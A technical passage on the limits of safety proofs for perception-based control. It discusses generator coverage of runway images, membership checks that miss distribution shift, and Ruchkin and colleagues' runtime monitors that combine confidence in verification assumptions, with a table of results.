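This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so the proof provides no information about the command that any other real image would cause. One of the trained generators produced only views between the centreline's painted dashes. A proof using that generator would have left out every image with a visible dash, and no one could have detected the omission from the proof.

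The researchers therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. The better generator came much closer to the training images, but few real images match a generated one exactly, so the proof covers almost none of them. Proving the property for every image within a chosen distance of a generated one would extend the proof to real images within that distance, but the bounds would be looser. The researchers left combining the generator with pixel noise to future work.

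The proof also covers only part of the generator's range. It limits the two extra inputs to values between −0.8 and 0.8, or 64% of the original square, because more extreme values produced unrealistic images. This limit hardly changed the distances between the training images and the generated ones, but the training images all came from one 200 m stretch of runway. Images from elsewhere, or in other weather, could be much further from anything the generator produces.

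### Conditions the membership check does not test

If a shadow makes the network report an offset of 1 m when the true offset is 8 m, a membership check can still pass. The error bound was supposed to rule out such an error, but the check does not test whether the image differs from the calibration data, the scene model or the generator's output.

Jahanshahi and Chen's vehicle shows how easily this can happen. Their calibration runs used random disturbances of up to 0.1 in acceleration, which mostly cancel out. The estimator never corrects its velocity estimate from the readings, so a constant disturbance of 0.1, such as a steady wind, would make the velocity error alone exceed the 0.0742 radius in about three quarters of a second. Every disturbance in that run would be within the stated limits, but the run would be unlike those in the calibration data.

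Geng and colleagues tested on blurred images, which they describe as a distribution shift. The shift is between the training and calibration data. The calibration and test runs had the same blur, so the conformal guarantee still applied. If blur appeared only after calibration, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Some of these conditions can be tested separately. With the runway filter, a designer could reject any image in which no box passes or two distant boxes pass. With an image generator, the system could measure how far the current image is from the nearest generated one, if the computation is fast enough. *ATOM-CBF* widens its error margin for measurements unlike the training data, which helps when an unfamiliar image gets a high uncertainty score.

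Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) make such tests part of the runtime check in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They list the assumptions behind a proof, build a monitor to estimate the probability that each one holds, and combine the results. Their example is an underwater vehicle that must keep a safe distance from a pipeline. One monitor represents the vehicle's possible states as weighted samples and computes the share of the weight in the verified region, so the membership check gives a graded answer. The other monitor tests whether the last four observations fit the models of motion and sensing used in the proof.

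The simplest way to combine the monitors' confidences is to multiply them. For example, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is correct if the assumptions fail independently and both monitors are well calibrated. A shared cause of failure, which Ruchkin and colleagues warn about, by itself makes the product too cautious. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, but the product is 81%. A cause that makes both monitors wrong is more dangerous, and that is a real possibility when they read the same sensor.

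They tested the method on a version of Mountain Car whose hill was sometimes too steep, and on the underwater vehicle, which had a jammed fin in about a third of the runs. The table gives the probability that a monitor assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
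| State in the verified region | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Observations fit the models | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination, fitted to joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Testing the models as well as the state improved the prediction in both cases, though for the underwater vehicle the product was only slightly better than the state monitor alone. The choice of violations also helped. Only 18% of the Mountain Car runs and 6% of the underwater runs remained safe when the assumptions failed, so detecting a violation usually meant predicting a failure.

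Because the assumptions guarantee safety, the combined monitor provably can't overestimate the probability of safety by more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold. In the experiments, however, the monitors' combined confidence exceeded the actual share of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in its worst confidence band in both systems. Calibrating the individual monitors more cautiously corrected this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly helped in Mountain Car, where the model monitor became even more overconfident in its predictions above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning and leaving the final decision to something else. They calibrated the monitors on labelled runs, so conditions missing from those runs can mislead the monitors as well as the perception network.
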